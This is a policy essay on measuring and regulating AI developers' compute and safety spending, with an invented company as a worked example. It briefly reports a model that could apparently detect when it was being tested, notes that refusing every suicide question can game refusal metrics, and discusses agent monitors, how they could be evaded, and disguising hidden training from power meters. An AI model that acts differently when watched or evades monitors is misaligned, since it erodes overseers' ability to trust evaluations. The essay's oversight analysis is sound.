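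OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for this work in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. That summer Sam Altman restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the company. The new wording no longer limited the promise to compute secured by 2023, but it let OpenAI count many more kinds of work. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures showing whether it kept either version. A pledge that stated the total compute, defined which work counted and required a yearly report would have been much easier to check.

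In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. For Calder, a third would be $481 million, eight times its narrow total. Because the proposal covers budgets, it would include salaries as well as chips. "Ethical use" could also include work on bias or privacy, which none of Calder's six lines mentions.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a legal minimum for safety work that would start at about 5% of a company's compute and later rise to about 25%. Calder used about $2.1 billion of compute in the period, so its minimum would start at about $105 million and rise to about $525 million. Only $40 million of the $60 million Calder spent on safety was for compute, and the rest went to staff and other costs.

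The AI Futures Project wants the first minimum to be low enough that it would do little harm even if companies in effect spent all of it on capability research, so that the government can work out the rules before much depends on them. A company could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. The think tank IFP prefers a conditional approach, in which the government would set thresholds for risky automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources into making such research safer, or into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

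No proposal offers strong evidence for its percentage. A third and a quarter are round numbers, and the right share presumably depends on how dangerous the models are and how much useful safety work the company could do with more money. A minimum could still be worthwhile if nearly everyone agrees that current shares are too low, but a legislature would probably struggle to justify the exact figure.

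### Two rules, one reason to relabel

Casper and colleagues propose an exemption for work that only reduces risks to society. It would cover, for example, removing child sexual abuse material from training data, fine-tuning models to refuse criminal requests and testing for national security risks.

Companies benefit from a low counted total under the exemption and from high reported safety spending under a minimum safety share, so both rules give them a reason to label capability work as safety work.

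Suppose one law covers projects that cost more than $1 billion and another requires 5% of research spending to go to safety. Under Casper and colleagues' rules, Calder's development compute comes to $1,094 million, or $1,054 million after the exemption, so the first law applies. The second law requires Calder to spend $72 million on safety, but it has spent only $60 million. Calder also spent $80 million on fine-tuning, which taught the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. If it labels $60 million of this as safety work, without changing the model, its counted cost falls to $994 million and its safety spending rises to $120 million. The first law then no longer applies, and Calder complies with the second.

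Calder would have some basis for the claim, because fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work. A fairer split might use the share of training examples that concern refusals. If that share were 10%, Calder could claim $8 million. But examples that teach a model to follow instructions reliably also help it follow safety instructions, so an accountant who wanted a larger figure could argue for a much higher share.

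Under Casper and colleagues' strict test, the work must not make the model more capable. This test suits an exemption, because a developer that fails to prove its case only has to count a somewhat higher cost. The test suits a minimum share less well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research and later made chatbots much more useful. A company that could count only work with no commercial value would have a reason to avoid such methods, including some that would make its models safer.

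A regulator could reduce the problem by using three labels: work that only reduces risk, work that reduces risk but also serves another purpose, and other research. The cost exemption would apply only to the first. A published safety share would list the first two separately, so readers could see how much of it came from mixed work. Developers would still argue about borderline projects, but they would gain less from a favorable label.

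### Publishing the work instead of judging its purpose

The AI Futures Project expects a regulator to struggle to distinguish safety research from capability research, because the company knows far more about each project and most projects mix the two. It therefore proposes letting almost any work count towards the compute minimum, as long as the company publishes the results and the code. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its rivals.

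Suppose Calder spends $20 million on a better training method that would save each large developer $30 million. Calder gains $10 million whether or not it publishes the method, but keeping it secret also gives Calder a lead over its competitors. If it has to publish, four competitors save $30 million each without spending anything. Calder would probably rather spend the money on secret research.

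The incentive is weaker under a legal minimum, however. Calder must spend the compute on something it will publish, so it can't save the $20 million by dropping the project. If a published safety project would bring it no profit and the training method would save it $30 million, Calder may still prefer the training method, because publishing the method removes the competitive advantage but not the company's own savings. The scheme therefore works best when companies care mainly about staying ahead, which describes the leading developers fairly well at the moment.

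Full publication would also make some research worse. A company that has to release all its code may avoid using its latest models and methods in safety experiments because rivals could copy them. Its researchers would study older systems instead, and their findings might not apply to the newest ones, which are the most dangerous. The AI Futures Project accepts this trade-off and suggests exceptions for material such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions case by case, but the auditors would ensure that any capability gains still became public.

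Some safety work is unsuitable for publication. A record of the prompts that led a model to give useful advice on making a virus would help people who want to make one, and a detailed account of a monitoring system would help people evade it. Companies could publish a summary, but someone would then have to judge whether it matched the work, which is the kind of judgement the scheme is meant to avoid. Publishing capability gains also spreads them to everyone, including developers with weaker safeguards. If safety research often improves models, a high minimum could speed up the whole industry.

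The AI Futures Project considers a second approach competitive with its own. Auditors would check that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its models. The regulator would then adjust the minimum to allow for those gains. The approach would keep secrets inside the company, but it would depend on auditors who understand the research almost as well as the researchers do.

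Dean and Larsen suggest something cheaper, in which each report would describe perhaps 30 projects labelled as non-capability work, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of that compute went to mislabelled projects, the chance that at least one would appear in the report is

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%

A reader would still have to tell from the company's short description that the project was mislabelled. But random selection would stop the company from showing only its best examples, and it looks like a sensible first step before full publication.

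### When safety work speeds up capability

Gan uses an economic model to ask where extra compute for safety should come from. In the model, one developer initially allocates 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Safety therefore gets about 9% of research compute, 1.5 times the share Anthropic estimates for itself.

The model covers the period between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The developer's compute doubles every six months. Capability advances at this pace:

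Pace = productivity of the current model × √(compute used for capability research)

Because the pace of progress varies with the square root of the compute used for capability research, halving that compute lowers the pace by only 29%. Stronger models also do research faster, so by the end of the period the same compute produces ten times as much progress as at the start.

Risk comes from each month with a capable but misaligned model and from each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later risk. A regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe, but it can't reduce service to customers by more than a fixed amount or delay any capability by more than a year.

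In Gan's model, moving compute from customers to safety early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. In both cases, customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period. Gan describes the results as a scenario built from judgements about risk, so they are not estimates of the real probability. The model also assumes that the danger stops growing once development reaches the endpoint, and that safety knowledge depends on the share of compute given to safety rather than the amount. If the amount matters more, a developer whose compute doubles every six months could learn about safety faster each month without raising its safety share, and an overseer who watched only the percentage would miss this.

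Spillover from safety research to capability changes both the benefits and the drawbacks of a safety rule. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing a constant safety share before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability. In that case, better models arrive sooner, which benefits customers but gives safety researchers less time to learn before each new danger appears. The regulator can't tell which shares are acceptable until it knows how large the spillover is.

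In its later proposal, the AI Futures Project would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety, leaving 5% for capability research. It assumes that the safety work would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute would. This doubles the effective share for capability research to 10%, which by a rough estimate from Gan's formula would raise the pace by 41% (a factor of √2). If a developer kept the 50% share that Gan starts with, the same spillover would raise the pace by only about 5%. Spillover therefore matters most when a regulator is trying hard to slow capability research, which is also when a developer has the strongest reason to choose safety projects that advance capability.

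The model also shows why a regulator would want a detailed breakdown of compute. Taking compute from capability research becomes the cheaper way to fund safety once that research uses more than about 64% of the total, even if customers could use all the compute it eventually frees. Gan concludes that Anthropic is above this level, because at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than paying customers. Excluding free use of Claude lowers that to at least 66%, and excluding roughly 4 points for safety leaves about 62%, some of which is internal work unrelated to research. Anthropic's accounts don't show whether the true figure is above or below 64%.

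### What spending says about safety

Before developers published any compute figures, researchers sometimes counted papers to measure safety research. In 2024 Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that safety made up 2% of AI research worldwide, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. The share was 5% among 172,621 papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021 and 1% in China. The count used a broad definition of safety that included problems such as bias.

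Paper counts work reasonably well for universities, which publish most of what they do, but badly for frontier developers. OpenAI didn't appear as a major contributor to AI research in the Georgetown study. Companies often publish safety work and keep their best capability research secret, so a count of their papers can make the safety share look much too high. The measured share can also fall for reasons unrelated to how much safety research a company does, for example if it moves its safety posts to a separate website that the researchers don't search.

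Spending is better evidence of effort, and compute has the further advantage that outsiders can check it. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

But paying for a safeguard doesn't guarantee that it is switched on. Anthropic ran 133 million chats between its models and contractors with its filters against biological weapons turned off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's February risk report hadn't considered the platforms where this happened, and the company later raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. No spending report would have revealed the gap, because Anthropic had paid to develop the filters. A list of every place where people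 or agents could use the models, with the safeguards active in each, would have been more likely to reveal it.

Outside reviewers can find other weaknesses by examining a company's evidence. Anthropic's February report used a staff survey to support part of its argument about the risk from AI that automates research. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. A larger research budget wouldn't have corrected these problems.

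Measures of results also have defects. Refusal rates are easy to collect, but Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well and still fail a person in crisis. Scores can also change when a tester switches from multiple-choice to open questions. Rodriguez reports a more worrying problem, which is that OpenAI's Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. When a model behaves differently in tests, a good score may be very weak evidence of safety, even if the test was expensive.

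Even an honestly reported score needs a margin of error. If Calder's model completes 12 of the 500 hacking tasks, its success rate is 2.4%, but with so few successes the true rate for tasks of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 4.1%. If the next model completes 18 tasks, an overseer can't be confident that it is more dangerous. A larger set of tasks would narrow the range, so in this case more spending would produce better information.

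Anthropic's figures on monitoring its own agents show what a report on results might contain. Infobae lists three measures, which are roughly how much of the agents' work the monitors see (coverage), how quickly they react (latency) and how often they pass a case on (escalation rate). In August, monitors screened more than a billion decisions and blocked at least 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A separate system that reviews the records afterwards flagged one or two in every 1,000 and sent about 50 urgent cases a week to human reviewers, according to Business Today.

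These numbers are more informative than the monitoring bill, but still ambiguous. A low blocking rate may mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. Calder could find out which by planting 200 forbidden actions in its agents' work without telling the people who run the monitor. If the monitor caught 180, Calder could report a 90% detection rate for actions of that kind, though not for tricks its testers hadn't thought of. If Calder then switched to a cheaper monitor that still caught 180, its safety spending would fall and an overseer would have little reason to object. If the new monitor caught only 120, the overseer would have a reason to step in that the spending figure alone would not have provided.

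## Using cost and compute figures to regulate and to track progress

Legislators already use cost and compute figures to decide which developers a law covers. These figures can also help an overseer track the pace of development and help a legislature set the budget of a public testing body, though both uses require other information too.

### Deciding which developers a law covers

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, is the best-known bill with a dollar threshold. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and that computation cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

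The bill required a developer to price the computation at the average market price of cloud compute when training began, regardless of what it had paid. This was sensible because it stopped a developer from escaping the bill by assuming that its chips would last longer. The developer still had to make a reasonable assessment of the average price, and advertised rents can be well above what customers pay.

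An earlier version of SB 1047 had no dollar test. According to thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, it covered models trained with 10²⁶ operations and any model likely to be as capable as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Legislators dropped the capability clause and added the $100 million condition, which addressed the complaint that cheaper chips would bring more and more companies under the law. Without the capability clause, the bill no longer covered a developer that reached a dangerous capability with less compute.

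New York's RAISE bill began with almost the same test and added a second one, for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS links the second test to the release of DeepSeek's R1. Legislators later removed that test, perhaps because a small model can be dangerous no matter how its developer made it. A Michigan bill covers a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer spent more than $100 million on compute for models in the previous 12 months.

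The table shows how these tests apply to two invented companies. Newcomer spent $2 billion of its investors' money on research last year and trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, but sells nothing yet. Follower trained only one model, which used better methods to match Calder's previous model and took Follower 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $60 million to train.

| Rule | Test | Newcomer | Follower |
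|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million | Covered | Not covered |
| Early RAISE bill | Much the same, or a distilled model costing $5 million | Covered | Only if distilled |
| SB 53 and final RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million of yearly revenue | Mostly not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the AI Office | Covered | Covered |
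| Michigan bill | Over $5 million for the model and $100 million in a year | Covered | Not covered |
| Carnegie proposal | Over $1 billion a year on AI research | Covered | Not covered |

A revenue test is easy to apply, because companies already have audited accounts, and it spares small businesses. But a new company could train the most dangerous model in the world without being covered, because it might not have sold anything yet. A law that covered companies with either high revenue or high research spending, as Anthropic has proposed, would close this gap.

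Only the EU rule covers Follower. That rule has a lower compute limit, and the AI Office can also designate a model below the limit if it poses a systemic risk. In his veto message, Newsom warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

### Covering companies instead of models

The $1 billion test in the table comes from *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper. Its sample law covers a company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Including planned spending lets the law apply before a large training run begins, but a regulator would need to see budgets as well as accounts to enforce this part of the test.

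Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument is that "a model" is a poor unit to regulate. A developer can combine several small models, each below a compute limit, into one powerful system. Some dangers also don't come from a particular model. For example, a company might let a foreign government steal a training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security systems. A law that covers the whole company can deal with these cases and doesn't have to define when an updated model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with financial regulation, where products change quickly and the law often regulates the bank instead of each product.

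A company could try to avoid regulation by dividing its research among subsidiaries. If Calder had split the $1,444 million research programme behind its previous model equally between two companies, each would have spent $722 million. Banking and labour law can already treat companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect attempts at evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. That seems right for outright splitting, but it is less clear for a joint venture with a cloud company, where each partner may pay for part of the research.

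A more serious objection is that the test would miss Follower. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if very dangerous capabilities became cheap, regulating the largest companies would not be enough, and they don't have a good answer for the companies behind the frontier. They still think the largest developers would need their own rules, since new kinds of danger would probably appear at those companies first.

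### Whether compute is a sign of risk

The best argument for compute thresholds is that regulators can apply them early. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, point out that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but can test the model only once it exists. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the model's design. Because compute tracks cost, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

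Compute is only indirectly connected to risk. More compute generally lowers a model's prediction error, lower error generally makes it more capable, and a more capable model can generally do more harm. Each step is imperfect, which weakens the overall connection. If the correlation at each step were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the overall correlation would be only about 0.8³, or 0.51. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude measure of risk. They would therefore use it only to choose which models need a closer look, and would then test those models to decide which safeguards they need.

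Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, makes the best-known case against compute thresholds. Hooker argues that governments never explained why they chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Better data, fine-tuning and extra computation when the model is used can all improve it without much more training. Hooker also lists small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which outperformed BLOOM with 4.5% as many parameters.

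These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 70% more compute than one with 176 billion parameters trained on 0.4 trillion tokens. Many of Hooker's small models were also newer than the large ones they beat, so the comparisons are better evidence that a fixed limit becomes outdated than that compute doesn't matter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

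That reply became less convincing in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's limit. Such models perform better when they reason for longer, so training compute alone can't show how capable they will be in use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes this as a serious threat to the whole approach, because a limit that also counted the computation used for answers would depend on what each customer did with the model. It adds that longer reasoning eventually stops helping, so an old model can't catch up with a new one just by running for longer.

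Hooker proposes a limit that moves automatically, for example to cover a fixed percentage of the models released each year, and an index that combines compute with other measures. A moving limit would avoid covering ever more models. But a developer might not know before training whether its model would be in the top group, and the rule would cover the same percentage even if every model had become dangerous. (Hooker ran the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, which had a commercial interest in the outcome, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.)

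Testing for dangerous abilities would be more accurate, but it is a poor way to decide whether a law applies, because a company covered only after finding a dangerous ability would have a reason not to look for one.

How much the inaccuracy matters depends on what happens to a company that crosses the limit. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if the law only requires a developer to register its model, a mistake creates some unnecessary paperwork. If the law bans a model or restricts its release, a mistake could be very expensive, and a government should have better evidence than a compute figure. This largely settles the disagreement for cost disclosure, which is mostly paperwork.

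### How quickly a fixed limit lets a capability through

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen an estimated 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI research. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another model could do it for 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year about two years later.

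This is the cost of running a model, whereas SB 1047 and similar rules count the cost of training one. The two can fall at different rates. A developer might spend a lot on training a small model so that it is cheap to run, and competition can lower prices even when the technology stays the same.

Estimates for training are much less certain. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by between 3-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on the estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about 10-fold, but had little data and called the method quite unreliable. If the price of compute stays the same, the cost of training falls at the same rate, and the time until a capability drops below a fixed dollar limit is

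Years = ln(cost today ÷ limit) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

The next table applies this formula to a $100 million limit and Calder's two models, whose final runs cost $270 million and $800 million at rental prices.

| Yearly fall in cost | Previous model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 11 months | 23 months |
| 10-fold | 5 months | 11 months |
| 13-fold, if training costs fell like running costs | 5 months | 10 months |
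| 60-fold | 3 months | 6 months |

Even at the slowest rate, another company could match Calder's previous model within a year for less than $100 million. Such a model would have fallen outside SB 1047 sooner, because the bill covered only models that also exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Calder's previous run used 1.35 × 10²⁶. If the compute needed fell 10-fold a year, then about seven weeks later a new model with the same abilities would need less than 10²⁶ operations.

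The limit would still cover the frontier, because it would catch the most expensive new models. But it could miss cheaper models with the capability that worried legislators when they chose the number. If Calder's previous model were the first that could help an amateur make a virus, the law would require Calder to take precautions, while a company that copied the achievement a year later might have no duties.

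A regulator could lower the limit as costs fall. If they fell 13-fold a year, a $100 million limit would become $7.7 million after one year and about $600,000 after two, and the law would then cover university laboratories. Lowering a compute limit would cause a similar problem, and even a fixed one already covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028 and 81 of them would exceed 10²⁶. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's public list had about 18 models above 10²⁵ and three above 10²⁶ in May 2026, though it can't include models whose compute nobody outside the company can estimate.

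No single threshold can track both the frontier and a fixed level of danger. A legislature could set a low threshold for inexpensive duties such as registration and a much higher one for outside audits, consistent with Heim and Koessler's advice that stricter duties should have higher thresholds. It would still need another safeguard against dangerous models that almost anyone could afford to train.

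### Separate triggers and regular updates

Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, with the law applying to any developer that crosses either one. A developer can lower one figure by raising the other. For example, it can reduce compute by replacing synthetic data, which takes a lot of computation but can be cheap, with data written by experts, which is expensive but takes no computation.

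Suppose one company trains a model with 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations, pays experts for most of its data, and spends $250 million in total. Another trains a model on mostly synthetic data with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, uses its own inexpensive chips, and spends $90 million. If the limits are 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, a law based only on compute covers just the second company, and one based only on actual cost covers just the first. A law that applies when a model exceeds either limit covers both companies, while one that requires it to exceed both covers neither. SB 1047 required both but used market prices instead of actual cost. At the rate for Calder's previous run, the second company's computation would have counted as about $400 million, so the law would have covered the second company but not the first.

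Separate limits on cost and computation also help when one figure is wrong or missing. For example, a company that buys data from another developer's model lacks an accurate computation figure. A company that uses its own chips can count operations more reliably than it can calculate cost. If both figures are available and one looks surprisingly low compared with the other, an auditor has a reason to investigate.

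Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that compute limits give developers another reason to find more efficient methods. The effect is probably small for a frontier developer, because halving the compute for a large run already saves it hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer that evades a limit by training for less time, without better methods, generally gets a weaker model, which partly achieves the law's purpose.

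Both limits need regular review because better algorithms reduce the operations and money needed to train a dangerous model. Cheaper chips also let a company do more training without reaching the dollar limit. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute limit from 2027, but not the dollar limit, according to Inside Global Tech. The dollar limit would only have followed consumer prices. If those rose by 3% a year while a dollar bought 49% more AI computation each year, the dollar limit would allow about 3.6 times as many operations after three years.

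Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing limits and accounting rules every three or six months. A legislature can hardly pass a new law that often, so it would have to let an agency change both, within bounds set by law. Developers also need some stability, so the agency could announce a new limit several months ahead and apply the old one to training runs that have already begun, unless tests showed a serious danger.

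### Following the pace of development

Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI. A sudden jump above trend might mean that a developer is preparing a large training run, so spending is useful as an early warning, but it is a poor measure of how fast the technology is improving.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same formula as Gan's model. In that formula, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, while a more capable AI model speeds up research with the same compute. The next table uses the formula to compare four changes at Calder, which now spends $7.0 billion a year on research compute.

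| What changes | Research compute spending | Research chip-hours | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rents rise by 25% | $8.75 billion | No change | No change |
| Calder uses twice as many chips | $14 billion | Up 100% | Up 41% |
| Someone finds a better training method | $7.0 billion | No change | A sudden gain |
| AI agents double the productivity of research, and Calder spends twice as much on running them | $7.4 billion | Up 6% | About twice as fast |

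An overseer who watched only spending would worry most about the second row and might overlook the last. Calder's internal use of its models costs $0.4 billion, so doubling it barely changes the total, even if those models now do much of the research. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a developer that gives research a constant share of its compute takes about 15 months to get halfway to AI that outperforms top experts, and about three months to go the rest of the way. Its research compute doubles every six months throughout, so a chart of its spending would not show the acceleration.

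Researchers disagree about how likely this is. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms depend on compute for experiments, not on the number of researchers. If that is true, experiment spending is a good guide to future progress, because a thousand more AI researchers would mostly wait for chips. It acknowledges, however, that its model would fail once AI could drive research without much more compute. An overseer should therefore watch experiments and internal agents separately, and take a rise in either seriously.

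Spending figures can also miss progress that comes from new methods. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Developers also spent more over this period, but the difference between the two groups suggests that a new method mattered a great deal, and its effect could not have been predicted from OpenAI's research budget.

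IFP therefore recommends that developers publish several kinds of information together, including how they divide their compute, how much of it runs experiments designed by AI, how often people review the work, and how much more capable their internal models are than their public ones. The evidence of acceleration so far is mixed. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A breakdown of research compute could help explain that disagreement, though spending figures couldn't settle it.

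### Sizing a public evaluator

Legislators can also judge public budgets by comparing them with developers' costs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the US government. IFP recommends that it have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, about what Anthropic now spends on compute every 18 hours. The America First Policy Institute has suggested $50–100 million.

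That comparison is not very useful, since an evaluator doesn't need to train frontier models or serve millions of customers. The cost of testing is a better starting point. Calder's test of hacking ability cost $320,000, almost all of it for specialists' time. If an evaluator ran ten tests of that size on each of four models a year from each of five developers, the 200 tests would cost $64 million. If half of the specialists' time went into writing tasks that the evaluator could reuse all year, the cost would fall to about $36 million. The proposed budgets are therefore about the right size for this amount of testing, but they leave limited room for secure buildings, the evaluator's own research or an emergency.

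Pay could be a bigger problem. The 2024 study of training costs put median pay for research staff at frontier developers at about $330,000 a year, including shares, and it has probably risen since. At that rate, 184 people would cost $61 million and leave $23 million for everything else. A legislature that wants CAISI to compete for the same experts would have to pay them more than most officials earn, or hire fewer people.

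The evaluator's budget doesn't have to grow as fast as developers' spending. If Calder spent four times as much next year but released the same number of models, the evaluator might run the same number of tests. Longer tasks and more dangerous abilities would make each test cost more, though, so the legislature should ask every year for the number of models, tests and staff hours along with the developers' totals.

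A small levy on research spending could pay for this. At 0.1%, Calder would pay $9.3 million a year, and nine companies of its size would cover CAISI's $84 million. The income would grow with the industry, but the levy would give developers another reason to underreport their spending. It would also make the evaluator's budget depend on the companies it tests, unless the legislature guaranteed a minimum.

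Cost figures can also help legislators budget for larger public projects. Suppose Calder's latest training run cost $800 million and a legislator proposed that a public laboratory build a frontier model for that amount. The rest of Calder's research budget would show that reaching the frontier probably costs far more.

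## Checking the figures and keeping them confidential

Developers calculate the figures that thresholds, levies and trend lines depend on, and they often benefit from a particular answer. An overseer can check some of these figures against other companies' records. It is much harder to check how a developer divides its compute between uses, because the developer usually holds the only records. That breakdown is also among the information rivals would most like to have.

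### The records behind each figure

| Figure | Record that could confirm it | Who holds the record | Strength of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | Audited accounts, contracts, bank payments | The developer, its auditor and its bank | Strong |
| Chip capacity | Invoices, leases, delivery records | Cloud companies and chip makers | Strong for rented chips, weaker for a developer's own |
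| Activity | Metered electricity | The utility or data-centre owner | Rough |
| Split between uses | Job logs | Usually the developer alone | Weak without further checks |

Checking total spending is routine. Auditors compare a company's books with its contracts, invoices and bank payments, and a listed company has to hire an auditor anyway. But auditors tolerate errors below a set limit, which for a company with little profit is commonly around 1% of total spending. For Calder that would be $127 million, or about a fifth of the $0.6 billion it spends on testing and safety research. A clean audit of the whole company is therefore weak evidence that the testing and safety figure is accurate, and a regulator would need to ask the auditor to examine that figure separately with a tighter limit.

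Suppliers' invoices can confirm how many chips a developer had. At $2 per chip-hour, Calder's $10 billion of compute spending buys 5 billion chip-hours a year. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, found that cloud providers already record each customer's hardware and hours for billing, and that customers would find these records very hard to alter. A regulator can use the records to calculate the most computation a customer could have done. It would need to add up the records of all the customer's suppliers, since a company could spread one training run across several. The check is weaker for a company such as Google that supplies its own chips. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house supply, but a regulator would probably also want delivery records from the chip factories.

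Electricity use gives a rougher check on whether the chips were working, and an inspector could use it to catch a large lie but not a modest one. Calder's final run took 400 million chip-hours, which at 1.4 kilowatts per chip and 75% of full power comes to 420 gigawatt-hours. If the chips could have averaged anywhere between 60% and 90% of full power, the same meter reading would fit any total from 333 million to 500 million chip-hours.

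Job logs come from the software that assigns work to chips. They record who started each job, how many chips it used and for how long. The label that gives a job's purpose comes from an employee, or from a rule that an employee wrote, and no supplier has a second copy. An auditor can at least check that nothing is missing:

Unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours supplied − chip-hours in the job logs − documented idle time

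Suppose Calder's logs account for 4.6 billion of its 5 billion chip-hours, and repair records account for another 250 million. The remaining 150 million are only 3% of the total, but Calder used just 108 million to train its previous model. A 3% tolerance, which an accountant would consider generous, could therefore hide an entire training run.

### What outsiders can see of the work

Cloud providers know how many hours a customer used. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and found that they often also collect data on power use and network traffic to keep their clusters running well. In 2024 a frontier training run would have stood out because it kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. In one set of experiments, programs trained on such data identified AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy.

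Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could lead to a false report to a regulator. For Calder, misclassifying 5% of its compute would be a $0.5 billion error, more than it spends on all its compute for testing and safety research. Providers also can't tell whether a customer ran a particular safety test without reading the customer's code and data.

Reinforcement learning, like the use of AI agents in research, makes training hard to separate from inference. The model learns from the results of practice tasks, and it uses inference to attempt them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of how it built its model, reports between 3.9 and 5.4 inference chips for every training chip in its largest reinforcement learning campaign. About four-fifths of the chips were therefore doing inference, although the whole campaign was model development. A provider that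 classified the work by its technical pattern could easily mistake most of it for serving customers.

Researchers have also tried to detect hidden training by measuring electricity from outside the chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a power meter identified most disguised training runs within a day. The best disguise the researchers found still escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but it needed 93% more compute to achieve the same result. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, compared the current drawn by a chip with recordings of the work its operator had declared. The method detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. It can fail without warning if the operator tampers with the reference recordings, so an inspector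 would need to supervise those recordings and occasionally test the monitor with known training. Kimpson used a very small model on a single chip, so the method may work less well in a large data centre.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a fuller system for checking large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights, and the developer would keep enough information to prove how it had trained them. Inspectors would track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly build a large cluster. The system is meant to keep models, data and training settings confidential.

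These methods suit a treaty or law that restricts large training runs. An overseer of Calder's costs instead needs to know what the $4.3 billion of compute for experiments was used for. It went to a great many jobs that nobody forbids, and someone has to read about a project to tell whether it was safety research or capability research. Special hardware may eventually help with narrower questions. Many recent chips have a protected area that can certify which code ran on them without revealing anything else, and Heim and colleagues suggest that a developer could use it to prove that it had run a particular evaluation. When they wrote, nobody had fully tested this in ordinary commercial use.

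### Estimates and margins of error

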